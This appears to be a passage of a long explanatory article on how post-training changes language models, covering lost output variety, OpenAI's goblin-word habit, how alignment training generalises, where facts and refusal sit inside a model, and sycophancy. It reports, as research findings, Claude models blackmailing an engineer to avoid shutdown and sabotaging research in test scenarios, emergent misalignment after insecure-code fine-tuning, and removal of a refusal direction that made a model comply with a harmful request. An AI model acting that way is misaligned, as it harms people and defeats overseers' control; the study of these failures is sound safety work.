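Researchers usually measure variety by sampling several replies to one prompt and comparing them, although they can also compare replies to different prompts. Wording and meaning need separate measures. Researchers measure variety in wording by counting distinct word sequences. To measure variety in meaning, they use another network to turn each reply into a list of numbers called an embedding, then compare the embeddings. The similarity of two embeddings is close to 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones.

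Later studies build on *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), which compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning. According to the summary in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), RLHF handled new inputs better, especially those very different from the training data, but gave much less varied outputs. Variety fell both among replies to the same prompt and across different prompts. With less variety across prompts, replies to quite different questions start to resemble one another, which helps people recognise an assistant's manner whatever they ask it.

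In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured variety in the classic pipeline by sampling ten replies to each prompt. When Gemma 2B summarised online posts, the share of distinct word sequences fell from 0.40 after SFT to 0.21 after RLHF, and the average similarity in meaning rose from 0.54 to 0.70. The same model lost less variety on general instructions, where distinct sequences fell from 0.19 to 0.17 and similarity rose from 0.68 to 0.77. Gemma 7B lost more than Gemma 2B on summaries, with similarity rising from 0.54 to 0.76.

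Replies lose more variety as training goes on. Shen and colleagues, at ByteDance, trained models of about 25 and 150 billion parameters with PPO and saw the entropy of their replies fall continuously. They found that variety fell fastest when a model was learning coarse differences between replies and missing finer ones. The trained model did only about as well as choosing the best of five replies sampled from the SFT model. This suggests that much of the effect of RLHF there was to make the better replies come up reliably and the others less often.

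### Variety among replies worth having

Some of the lost variety may be rambling or off-topic replies that nobody would miss. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures "effective semantic diversity", which counts differences in meaning only among replies that are good enough to be useful.

The researchers used 108 open-ended programming tasks that each described an input and let the model decide what to do with it. Models wrote 32 programs for each task. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something, and two valid programs had the same meaning if they gave the same outputs. The score was the share of program pairs that differed in meaning. Two invalid programs never counted as different, even if they looked different. For 100 story prompts, an AI judge rated the stories'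 quality and how much they overlapped in concept and theme.

The table compares SFT models with preference-tuned models from the same families. The numbers are effect sizes, which give the difference between averages in standard deviations. An effect size above 0.8 or below -0.8 is usually considered large.

| Measure | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | +0.97 | +2.36 |
| Variety in meaning, counting quality | +0.77 | +1.54 |
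| Variety in wording | −0.83 | +1.48 |
| Variety in program structure | −1.30 | n/a |
| Automatic measure of difference, ignoring quality | −1.86 | −2.39 |

Preference-tuned models wrote programs that looked more alike but did a wider range of useful things. Their stories used more varied words, but the judge rated the stories as more alike when it ignored quality. Reinforcement learning produced most of the gain in useful variety for programs, while direct preference optimization (DPO) alone did not beat supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on that measure by a statistically significant margin.

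The gain comes from having more usable replies to choose from. Among valid programs alone, Shypula and colleagues found more duplicates from the preference-tuned models than from the SFT models. Their score for a pair of stories multiplies the quality of both stories by the difference between them, so it too can rise while variety falls. To use invented numbers, two stories of quality 0.5 that differ by 0.8 score 0.20, while two of quality 0.9 that differ by only 0.4 score 0.32. This kind of measure suits someone who wants a batch of working programs, but it is less useful to a reader who finds the stories good but too alike.

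### Which stage does the narrowing?

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used the public checkpoints of Olmo 3 to measure the loss at each stage. They sampled 16 replies per prompt on 15 tasks from the 7-billion-parameter models, and compared only the final answers of the reasoning models. The table gives the change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

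| Olmo 3 line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (explicit reasoning) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct (conversation) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | n/a | n/a | −7 | 93 |

In both full pipelines, SFT accounts for the largest loss. The Think line learned from the replies of only two other models, and the team thinks this is why it lost so much variety so early. The Instruct line started from the Think model after SFT and then trained on replies from a wider range of sources, which restored a median of 40 per cent of the lost variety. DPO then removed much of what had been restored. The two lines ended up in nearly the same place, so broader data seems to have delayed the loss more than prevented it. The team's explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet trained two models that differ only in how many sources their SFT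 replies came from.

RL-Zero's versions were more varied but less accurate, solving between 50 and 61 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93 per cent for Think and 80 per cent for Instruct.

Replies can also become more alike in meaning even as their wording becomes more varied. On story prompts, the Think model's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories also improved, with both finished assistants beating the base model in more than 97 per cent of quality comparisons on these prompts.

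On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the lost variety came from removing wrong answers and how much from narrowing among right ones. Narrowing among right answers accounted for less than 10 per cent of the loss on one set of programming problems, 57 to 64 per cent in mathematics, and 83 per cent for instructions with checkable constraints.

Olmo 3 can't show what classic RLHF does, because human preferences affect its training only indirectly. In other pipelines, the loss of variety is split differently between the training stages. In Shypula and colleagues' programming tasks, SFT had no significant effect on the automatic measure of variety that ignores quality, while preference tuning caused a large drop. For stories, SFT caused a large drop and preference tuning caused another. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*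 also found that SFT and reward-based training affect variety in next-token predictions differently from variety in whole replies. The evidence doesn't support attributing the loss to the preference stage alone, particularly when the SFT replies all come from one or two models.

### Do different assistants give the same answers?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested how much variety a user would gain by switching assistants. It collected 50 replies from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users. Replies from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 on 79 per cent of requests. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced identical mottos for a self-help page.

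Those figures should be compared with the similarity of different answers to the same prompt, because any two sensible answers will share a topic and vocabulary. Replies to unrelated prompts have a similarity of only about 0.1. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared replies that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as metaphors of time as a river and as a thief. The median similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to add variety. That share is two to three times the baseline, a much smaller excess than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggests.

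The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers in two dimensions and saw a large group around rivers and a smaller one around weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled replies from 43 of the original models and found one dominant idea rather than two, with a river in 90.2 per cent, weaving in only 3.3 per cent, and a long tail of rarer images. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity.

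We can't tell from either study whether people would have given more varied answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of them. The best rewordings of the request, such as telling the model that it is a poet who avoids clichés, reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable replies from 48 per cent to about 35. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

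The cause of the similarity between models is also unknown. Jiang and colleagues mention shared training data and text generated by other models as possible causes. They did not make the comparison between assistants and their base models needed to attribute the similarity to preference training.

### A poorer match to human behaviour

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability each model gave to what people did. Base models predicted people's behavior better than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison. The average effect was small, at 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models.

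The gap has grown, however. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it went from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people. The post-trained models were also worse at picking people's most likely response, so the gap isn't just because their output is less random and misses people's occasional lapses. The largest gaps were in tasks on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers overwrites the human errors and shortcuts that a base model has learned.

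These results cover post-training as a whole and don't show that the loss is inevitable. A model fine-tuned on data from some of these experiments predicted behaviour better than its base model on tasks it had not trained on, with an effect size of 0.28.

### Rewarding variety during training

If the reward causes some of the sameness, developers can try rewarding variety too. Sun and colleagues added a curiosity bonus. As the policy writes, a small extra network predicts the policy's internal state after the next token. A large prediction error means that the text has become unfamiliar, and the policy then receives a bonus if the token it chose was not the most likely one. The network's predictions improve during training, so familiar choices gradually stop receiving the bonus.

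On summaries, the bonus restored 8 to 51 per cent of the variety in wording that RLHF had removed, depending on the model, but only 6 to 18 per cent of the variety in meaning. The reward model's scores for summaries held steady or rose slightly, while its scores for general instructions fell a little for two of the four models. The same reward model was used to train the policy, so its scores are weak evidence that people would like the replies as much.

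*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Darling, a method that directly rewards differences in meaning. A trained classifier sorts a group of replies to the same prompt by meaning. The method then multiplies each reply's quality reward by a score based on the share of the other replies that differ from it. A good reply unlike any other in the group gets the highest reward, and an unusual but bad one gets little.

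The table shows results for two Llama models that had already been post-trained. The win rate comes from a chat benchmark that corrects for length and uses GPT-4o as the judge. The last column gives the average number of replies with distinct meanings on a novelty test.

| Model | Training | Win rate (%) | Distinct replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 31.9 | 5.28 |
| | GRPO, quality only | 48.7 | 2.08 |
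| | Darling | 55.2 | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None added | 44.6 | 2.95 |
| | GRPO, quality only | 73.3 | 2.31 |
| | Darling | 80.4 | 4.26 |

Training for quality alone cut the smaller model's distinct replies by more than half. Darling avoided that loss and also scored higher on quality, which the team attributes to the policy exploring more during training. This is a stronger result than the curiosity bonus achieved, although AI judges gave the quality scores and the method needs a reliable classifier of meaning. The starting models had already been trained as assistants, so keeping their variety doesn't mean recovering a base model's.

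One of the team's examples also suggests a drawback of Darling training. A user asked for the name of one shop for a leather wallet and said there was no need for the whole thought process. The original 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" all four times. After Darling training, it named Bellroy twice and Fossil and Coach once each, but every answer included the kind of long justification the user had asked it to leave out.

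## Does a trained style stay where it was trained?

Developers sometimes want a style in only one setting, but it can spread to others. ChatGPT, for example, offered users a choice of personalities, and OpenAI used a special reward to train the one called Nerdy. The model began talking about goblins even to people who had never chosen Nerdy. The reweighting formula would predict no change in those conversations, because the reward doesn't apply there.

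### The goblin investigation

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI was checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include both words. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, but nobody found the increases especially alarming.

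Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, some users complained of seeing the word "goblin" in "almost every conversation". This time OpenAI looked at where the mentions came from. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin". Its replies therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as ChatGPT's other replies.

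Some of that was to be expected, because the personality's system prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and included an instruction to undercut pretension with playful language. But the published wording doesn't mention creatures, and a prompt that stayed the same would not explain why mentions of goblins increased from one model to the next.

OpenAI suspected that the training was responsible. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare replies written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the replies with these words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets audited. That figure measures how often the reward scored them higher, not by how much, but a small difference can be enough to make a word overused,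 as with some words in medical abstracts.

The team then tracked mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The reward applied only with the prompt, but mentions without it rose by nearly the same proportion, though from a much lower starting point.

This is strong evidence that the habit was not confined to Nerdy. It is weaker evidence that the Nerdy reward caused the rise elsewhere, because anything in training that favoured creature words everywhere would also have raised both rates. Retraining the model without that reward, but with everything else unchanged, would have distinguished the two explanations, but OpenAI describes no such run. Given the audit, the reward is still the most likely cause. The GPT-4o sycophancy episode was simpler because users' ratings already came from ordinary conversations.

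### How the habit outlived the personality

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop that could have spread the creatures further. The reward favours playful replies, some of which mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often during training. Developers often reuse a model's replies as examples for SFT, so some of the goblins end up in the examples, and the next round of training teaches the model to reproduce them. By then the habit no longer depends on the original reward, because SFT trains the model to imitate every word in an example.

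A search of the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of creatures fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data containing creature words, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded Nerdy replies from the comparison. This fits the feedback loop but doesn't prove it, because the habit could have come from the reused examples, the reward, or both.

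When employees tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, they immediately noticed its references to goblins, and OpenAI resorted to a written instruction to limit them. Gizmodo reported that the Codex system prompt included, twice, an instruction never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Such an instruction works only where it is present, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it for users who want the references restored.

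### Training that does not carry over

Developers of AI assistants often have the opposite problem. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape the character of Anthropic's assistant Claude often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey leads research on how these models work internally, and he offers this judgement as a reason for new research. The most directly relevant experiments come from his colleagues at Anthropic.

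*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) begins with a case where the effects of RLHF did not carry over to a new setting. In fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models acted as agents, using tools such as email to pursue a goal, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Almost all of the RLHF meant to make the models harmless had used ordinary chat without tools, which had been enough while people mostly used them for chat. The team believes that when the models were given tools and a dramatic plot, they fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories.

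The team thinks it unlikely that later training rewarded such behaviour by accident, because misbehaviour declined during reinforcement learning even in a model that had received none of the new remedies.

The obvious remedy was to train on scenarios like those in the test. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of extra training, averaged over scenarios that gave it an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

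| Extra training | Tokens (millions) | Misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Test-like scenarios, resisting temptation | 30 | 15 |
| The same, with replies that reason about ethics | about 30 | about 3 |
| The same, with more data | about 85 | about 1 |
| Chats advising users on their own dilemmas | 3 | about 1 |

Training on ten thousand examples of resisting nearly the same temptation barely helped. Choosing examples by their scores from the preference model Anthropic used for RLHF did even worse, and the team suspects that those scores were a poor measure of conduct in such situations.

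The result in the last row is surprising because the user faces the dilemma in those chats, and Claude only gives advice. Claude uses no tools and has nothing at stake, yet the training carried over to scenarios in which it acts for itself. This training also worked best on a separate automated audit covering many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on test-like scenarios lowered the test score without reducing misbehaviour on the audit, which made the test a poorer guide to the model's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had trained on the newer material.

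Kutasov and colleagues say the model learned reasons as well as actions from the advice data. Claude produced this data by drafting replies and then rewriting them to fit Anthropic's constitution. Without the rewriting step, misbehaviour went back up to 19 per cent. This shows that the quality of the replies mattered a great deal, but not whether the reasons made the difference, because rewriting can change the advice as well as the explanation.

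Some of the training that carried over didn't resemble conversation. The team trained the model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories of AIs behaving well, none written with the blackmail test in mind. A large enough mixture cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning on one or two Claude models, though the team reports similar effects when it used the same prompts in reinforcement learning. The experiments also concern conduct, which may spread differently from a verbal tic.

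Training on benchmarks doesn't always produce a narrow fix, either. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to train away ten failings, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Each agent had to improve several benchmarks at once while largely preserving general ability, which may have ruled out fixes that suited only one test. This is a guess, and testing it would require a separate experiment comparing this approach with single-benchmark training.

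### What might decide whether a habit spreads

Narrow training can change far more than style. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned assistants on replies containing code with security holes. The models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that was presented as educational in the prompt. The experiment used SFT without human feedback, so it does not show that RLHF has the same effect. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons, the small units of the network, before and after fine-tuning in models with this kind of broad misbehaviour. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions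 the neurons had already acquired in pretraining.

If a narrow update adjusts functions that the model also uses elsewhere, we should expect some spread. But each of these models uses the same weights in every context, including the models whose training failed to carry over, so shared weights alone can't explain why goblins spread and good conduct in chat did not.

Whether a trained style stays in its training context may depend partly on how distinctive that context is to the model. In a toy calculation, suppose the log-odds of a creature word are s + k·c when the Nerdy prompt is present and s when it is absent. Here s comes from the shared weights, c is specific to the Nerdy context, and k is how strongly the prompt registers inside the model. Rewarding the word under the Nerdy prompt raises both s and c, but c rises k times as much and is then multiplied by k in the log-odds. The fraction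 of the increase that comes from s, and so also appears without the prompt, is therefore 1/(1 + k²). The table uses invented values and a reward that raises the log-odds under the prompt by 2.

| Strength of the prompt (k) | Fraction through s | Odds with the prompt | Odds without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.9 | × 7.4 | × 6.0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | × 7.4 | × 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.1 | × 7.4 | × 1.2 |

The near-equal growth that OpenAI saw resembles the first row. The prompt clearly affected the model, since goblins were much more common with it. In the toy model, that would mean c started high because of the playful instructions, and training then mostly raised s.

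The calculation also suggests that a habit can be confined to one kind of prompt by also training on ordinary prompts where the same words lose reward. Those examples push s down while the Nerdy examples push c up. Without them, the training data contains no evidence that the reward for mentioning goblins depends on the prompt. Training an assistant to refuse out-of-scope requests calls for the same kind of contrast.

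Researchers have only partly tested the role of context, and they have mostly studied conduct rather than style. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) examines the goblin case with an experiment that uses several system prompts, including a nerdy mentor, a plain helpful assistant and a string of random text. In a test by Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 was significantly more likely to sabotage cancer research when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". It often misbehaved under its own name too, but some of its good conduct evidently depended on the name. After training on the constitution, models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

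Making the training contexts less uniform helped. The team took reinforcement learning prompts from ordinary chat, left the user's request unchanged, and added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts. The tools were never useful for the request, but the model still improved somewhat faster on scenarios where it acts as an agent. Because the tools and system prompts changed together, the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

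The reuse of model outputs is the least tested part of OpenAI's account. The company found creature words in the SFT data, but it reports no comparison between a model trained on that data and one trained on a clean version. The Claude experiments show that reuse can move a behaviour out of the context that produced it. To get replies that reason about ethics, the team added instructions to the system prompt, such as to operate transparently and defer to people on important decisions, then deleted those instructions before training. The model learned to behave as if they were still there, and misbehaviour fell to about 3 per cent, compared with 15 per cent after training on replies written without them. In the same way, a model would learn to mention goblins without the Nerdy prompt if Nerdy replies containing them entered the training data without that prompt. OpenAI doesn't say whether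 the prompts stayed with the replies.

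## Does the training change what the model knows?

Post-training can spread a habit from one context to another through the same weights that store what the model learned about the world in pretraining, so it could also damage that knowledge or add to it.

Saying that a model knows a fact can mean several things. The weights may store the fact, so that some prompt would bring it out. The model may be able to retrieve it in response to the current prompt. And the model may tend to include the fact in its replies once it has retrieved it. If a bank's assistant gives the wrong capital for Australia, the fact may be missing from the weights, or the prompt may have failed to bring it out. If the assistant declines to discuss geography, we can't tell from its reply whether the weights store the fact or whether the model could retrieve it.

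### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 that post-training hardly changes what a model knows. They had made an assistant called LIMA by fine-tuning a base model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and it followed instructions well. Under their "superficial alignment hypothesis", a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pre-training", and alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. LIMA showed that a model can learn a good manner from very little data, but this is only indirect evidence about whether post-training changes its knowledge.

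Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing a tuned model with its base model token by token. The tuned model answered a question, always choosing its most probable next token. At each point in the answer, they gave the base model the same question and the answer so far, and checked where the tuned model's next token ranked among the base model's predictions. For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, that token ranked first 77.7 per cent of the time and in the top three 92.2 per cent of the time.

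Most of the tokens that moved further were stylistic or cautionary, such as "However", "Thank", "sorry" and "Remember". In one answer, the base model would also have chosen the key word "Chihuahua" and the tokens giving the dog's weight and length. The two models differed most at the start of a reply. Once the reply had begun in an assistant's voice, the base model mostly continued it in the same way.

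Counting tokens understates the effect a few of them can have. In a 200-token reply, 7.8 per cent is about 16 tokens, and a single "cannot" near the start can decide whether the rest is an answer or a refusal. The test also gives the base model the tuned model's opening words, which help it retrieve the answer. The test is therefore good evidence that the facts in these replies were already stored, but it doesn't show that the base model would have found them unaided.

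Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour without any tuning. They gave a base model a system prompt and three example exchanges before each question. On strong base models, this matched or beat tuned versions such as Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 2 70B Chat.

The hypothesis was hard to settle partly because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with something measurable. The complexity of a task T at a score δ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reaches that score:

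C(T, δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

C(T, δ | θ) is the same quantity when the program can also use a model's weights, θ. The difference between the two is the information the model holds about the task. Under the hypothesis, many tasks have a large C(T, δ) but a small C(T, δ | θ) when the model is pretrained. A program may contain fine-tuning examples, weight changes or a prompt, so several kinds of evidence for the hypothesis can be compared on one scale.

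Nobody can compute the shortest program, but any program that works sets an upper limit on its length. The team tested SmolLM3 3B and two Olmo 3 models on mathematics, translation and instruction following. Programs as short as 151 kilobytes, about the size of one image, were enough for strong performance on some of these tasks. Getting the best performance from a base model could take a program of megabytes or even gigabytes, while a post-trained model reached the same level with a far shorter one. Post-training therefore made that performance much easier to reach. The measure can't show whether a program of several gigabytes only brings out knowledge the model already has, because a program that long could also add new knowledge.

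### Test scores before and after

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after RLHF on multiple-choice questions from a range of exams. The base model averaged 73.7 per cent and the tuned model 74.0 per cent. A large general loss of knowledge would have lowered the average, though losses on some exams could be hidden by gains on others. Because the questions ask only for a letter, the scores depend little on how willing the model is to answer.

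Ouyang and colleagues did find that InstructGPT scored worse than GPT-3 on several other benchmarks, including the reading tests SQuAD and DROP and French-to-English translation. They called this an "alignment tax", meaning a loss of ability that comes with making a model behave as people want.

Their remedy was to mix pretraining data into the reinforcement learning, which adds one term to the objective:

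γ · (average log-probability of pretraining text)

where γ controls how strongly the model must keep predicting ordinary text. This greatly reduced the losses, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Strengthening the KL penalty instead worked less well. It lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on the two reading tests.

SQuAD and DROP supply the passage that contains the answer, so a model can lose points on them by getting worse at extracting an answer or putting it in the expected form. The alignment tax is therefore not simply a measure of forgotten facts.

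### Where facts sit in the network

Researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether training moves or overwrites facts. A language model processes a prompt in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared these states in base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

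They located facts with causal tracing, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. Take the statements "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". The prompt gives the model four labelled examples and then asks whether the statement is true. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on the true statement and save every hidden state.
2. Run it on the false statement and save those states too.
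3. Run the false statement again, but replace one state, such as the one for the city's name at layer 10, with the matching state from the true run.

If the answer now moves from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", the replaced state carried information that mattered to the judgement. The team measured this shift using log(P(TRUE)/P(FALSE)). They repeated the replacement for every token and layer and averaged the results over many pairs of statements to map where the model stores and uses such facts. The effects were strongest at the subject, the object and the last token of the prompt.

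The maps for base and Instruct Llama were almost the same. Their correlation ranged from 0.9805 to 0.9978 across seven sets of statements, which covered cities, comparisons of numbers, Spanish vocabulary and facts taken from a fine-tuning dataset. Mistral's correlations were similar, except for one fine-tuned version on a set of statements that it judged very badly.

These figures make the match look a little closer than it was. Before comparing the maps, the team set all values in the lower half of the range to zero, so the maps agreed exactly wherever neither showed a strong effect. Some values still differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The statements were also very simple. Even so, the maps are hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training reorganises where a model stores facts.

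Du and colleagues also copied states from one model into the other. States from the base model almost always worked in the tuned model, but copying in the other direction often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations usable and develops new ones. The new representations don't necessarily contain new facts, because the tuned model may encode a familiar fact in a form that the base model's later layers can't use.

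### Truth stays put while refusal changes

Hidden states also carry information about whether a statement is true. Subtracting the average state for false statements from the average for true ones gives a direction, and a state's position along it indicates how strongly the model represents the statement as true. Du and colleagues found that this direction hardly changed in post-training. On all six sets of statements they tested, a classifier built from the base model's direction classified Instruct Llama's states about as accurately as one built from Instruct Llama's own direction, with accuracies less than 4 percentage points apart. Adding the base model's direction to Instruct Llama's states also flipped answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as well as adding Instruct Llama's own.

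The team found a refusal direction in the same way, using harmful and harmless instructions, and this one did change. The table shows how often Instruct Llama refused 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests after the team removed or added a direction taken from each model. The SFT model is a separate model trained from the same base.

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removing it (%) | Harmless requests refused after adding it (%) |
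|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98 | 0 |
| Base model | 95 | 8 |
| SFT model | 36 | 98 |
| Instruct model | 1 | 100 |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect on the tuned model, while the tuned model's own direction worked almost perfectly. In one example, Instruct Llama normally refused a request for instructions on making explosives, but began to comply once the team removed its refusal direction. Its training had evidently taught it to refuse without erasing what it would otherwise have written. The refusal score only measures whether a reply starts with a phrase such as "I can't", not whether the instructions were correct.

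Du and colleagues also tested one possible reason why base and tuned models differ in confidence. Entropy neurons are units that spread out or concentrate a model's probabilities without changing which token is most likely. The team identified ten in each model. Base and tuned versions shared eight to ten of them (eight for Llama Base and Instruct), and the shared neurons had almost the same properties before and after training. The change in confidence must therefore have another cause.

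Studies of the weights also find continuity with the pretrained model. In *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, He and Cao (2026) split each weight matrix into a rotation, a set of stretches and another rotation. Supervised fine-tuning multiplied the main stretches by nearly the same factor throughout the model and turned both rotations in nearly the same way. A model with the same architecture but different pretraining data showed no such pattern. He and Cao take this as a sign that fine-tuning reuses the structure built in pretraining. This is plausible, but a large enough rotation can still change what a layer computes, and they did not study RLHF.

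### How a user's opinion displaces the right answer

A model can answer a question correctly when asked plainly, then give a wrong answer because the user suggested it. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced how this happens. They used multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and engineering that a model answered correctly even when they reordered the options. They then added a line such as "I believe the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. For 32.8 per cent of these questions, at least one of the three possible wrong opinions changed Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's answer.

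The team copied hidden states from the plain run into the run with the user's opinion, one layer at a time. Information about the opinion reached the last token from about layer 12, but the model did not settle on an answer until layer 17. A few early attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, carried the user's opinion, and later heads retrieved the answer.

Chen and colleagues then replaced the output of the four most influential early heads with their output from the plain run, on the questions where the model had given in. The share of sycophantic answers fell from 100 to 13.5 per cent. The early heads seem to carry a pointer to the option the user prefers, and the later heads seem to follow that pointer. Copying an early head's output into an unrelated question had only about a fifth of the effect of copying a later head's. When the user only asked "Are you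 sure?", a largely different set of heads was involved, and several of them appeared to suppress the original correct answer.

To see what post-training contributed, the team compared base and Instruct Llama. They scored each head from 0, where copying its output has no effect, to 1, where copying it fully restores the original answer. The ten strongest answer-fetching heads averaged 0.118 in one model and 0.117 in the other. The ten strongest opinion-carrying heads in Instruct Llama averaged 0.116 there and 0.051 in the base model.

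The doubling probably overstates the change, because the team chose those ten heads for being strong in the tuned model. Across all the early heads, a line fitted to the two models' scores had a slope of 1.33, compared with 1.01 for the later heads. This smaller difference still supports the conclusion that post-training left the mechanism for retrieving answers almost unchanged and made the user's opinion more influential. The comparison covers only one pair of models and doesn't separate the effect of human feedback from the rest of post-training.

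### When answers don't use what the model represents

*Represented but misread* examines whether post-training changes what a model represents or how it turns that into an answer. The study covers six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions: two sizes of Gemma 3, Qwen3 8B, OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. In the main test, the models classified German texts as written by a person or an AI. Simple classifiers called probes did the same using the models' hidden states.

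The results are in d′, a measure of how well a judge tells two classes apart. It is zero at chance and negative if the judge tends to get them backwards. A d′ of 1.35 means that, given a random AI text and a random human text, the judge rates the AI text as more AI-like 83 per cent of the time.

The probes had a median d′ of 1.35 on short chat messages, 2.66 on newspaper articles and 3.70 on textbook summaries, so the models had usable information. Their own answers didn't reflect it, and often scored close to zero or below. Post-training lowered those scores by 0.34 on average (95 per cent confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56), though the effect varied a lot with the model and the wording of the prompt. A drop of 0.34 would reduce a judge who is right about 60 per cent of the time to chance. Classifiers based only on word frequencies did at least as well as the probes, so the models didn't need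 any special insight into AI writing.

Post-training helped on a different task, in which the models judged whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes on all six base models separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly. The table gives the d′ of the models' own answers, where the maximum possible value is 4.54.

| Model | Base | After SFT | Final |
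|---|---|---|---|
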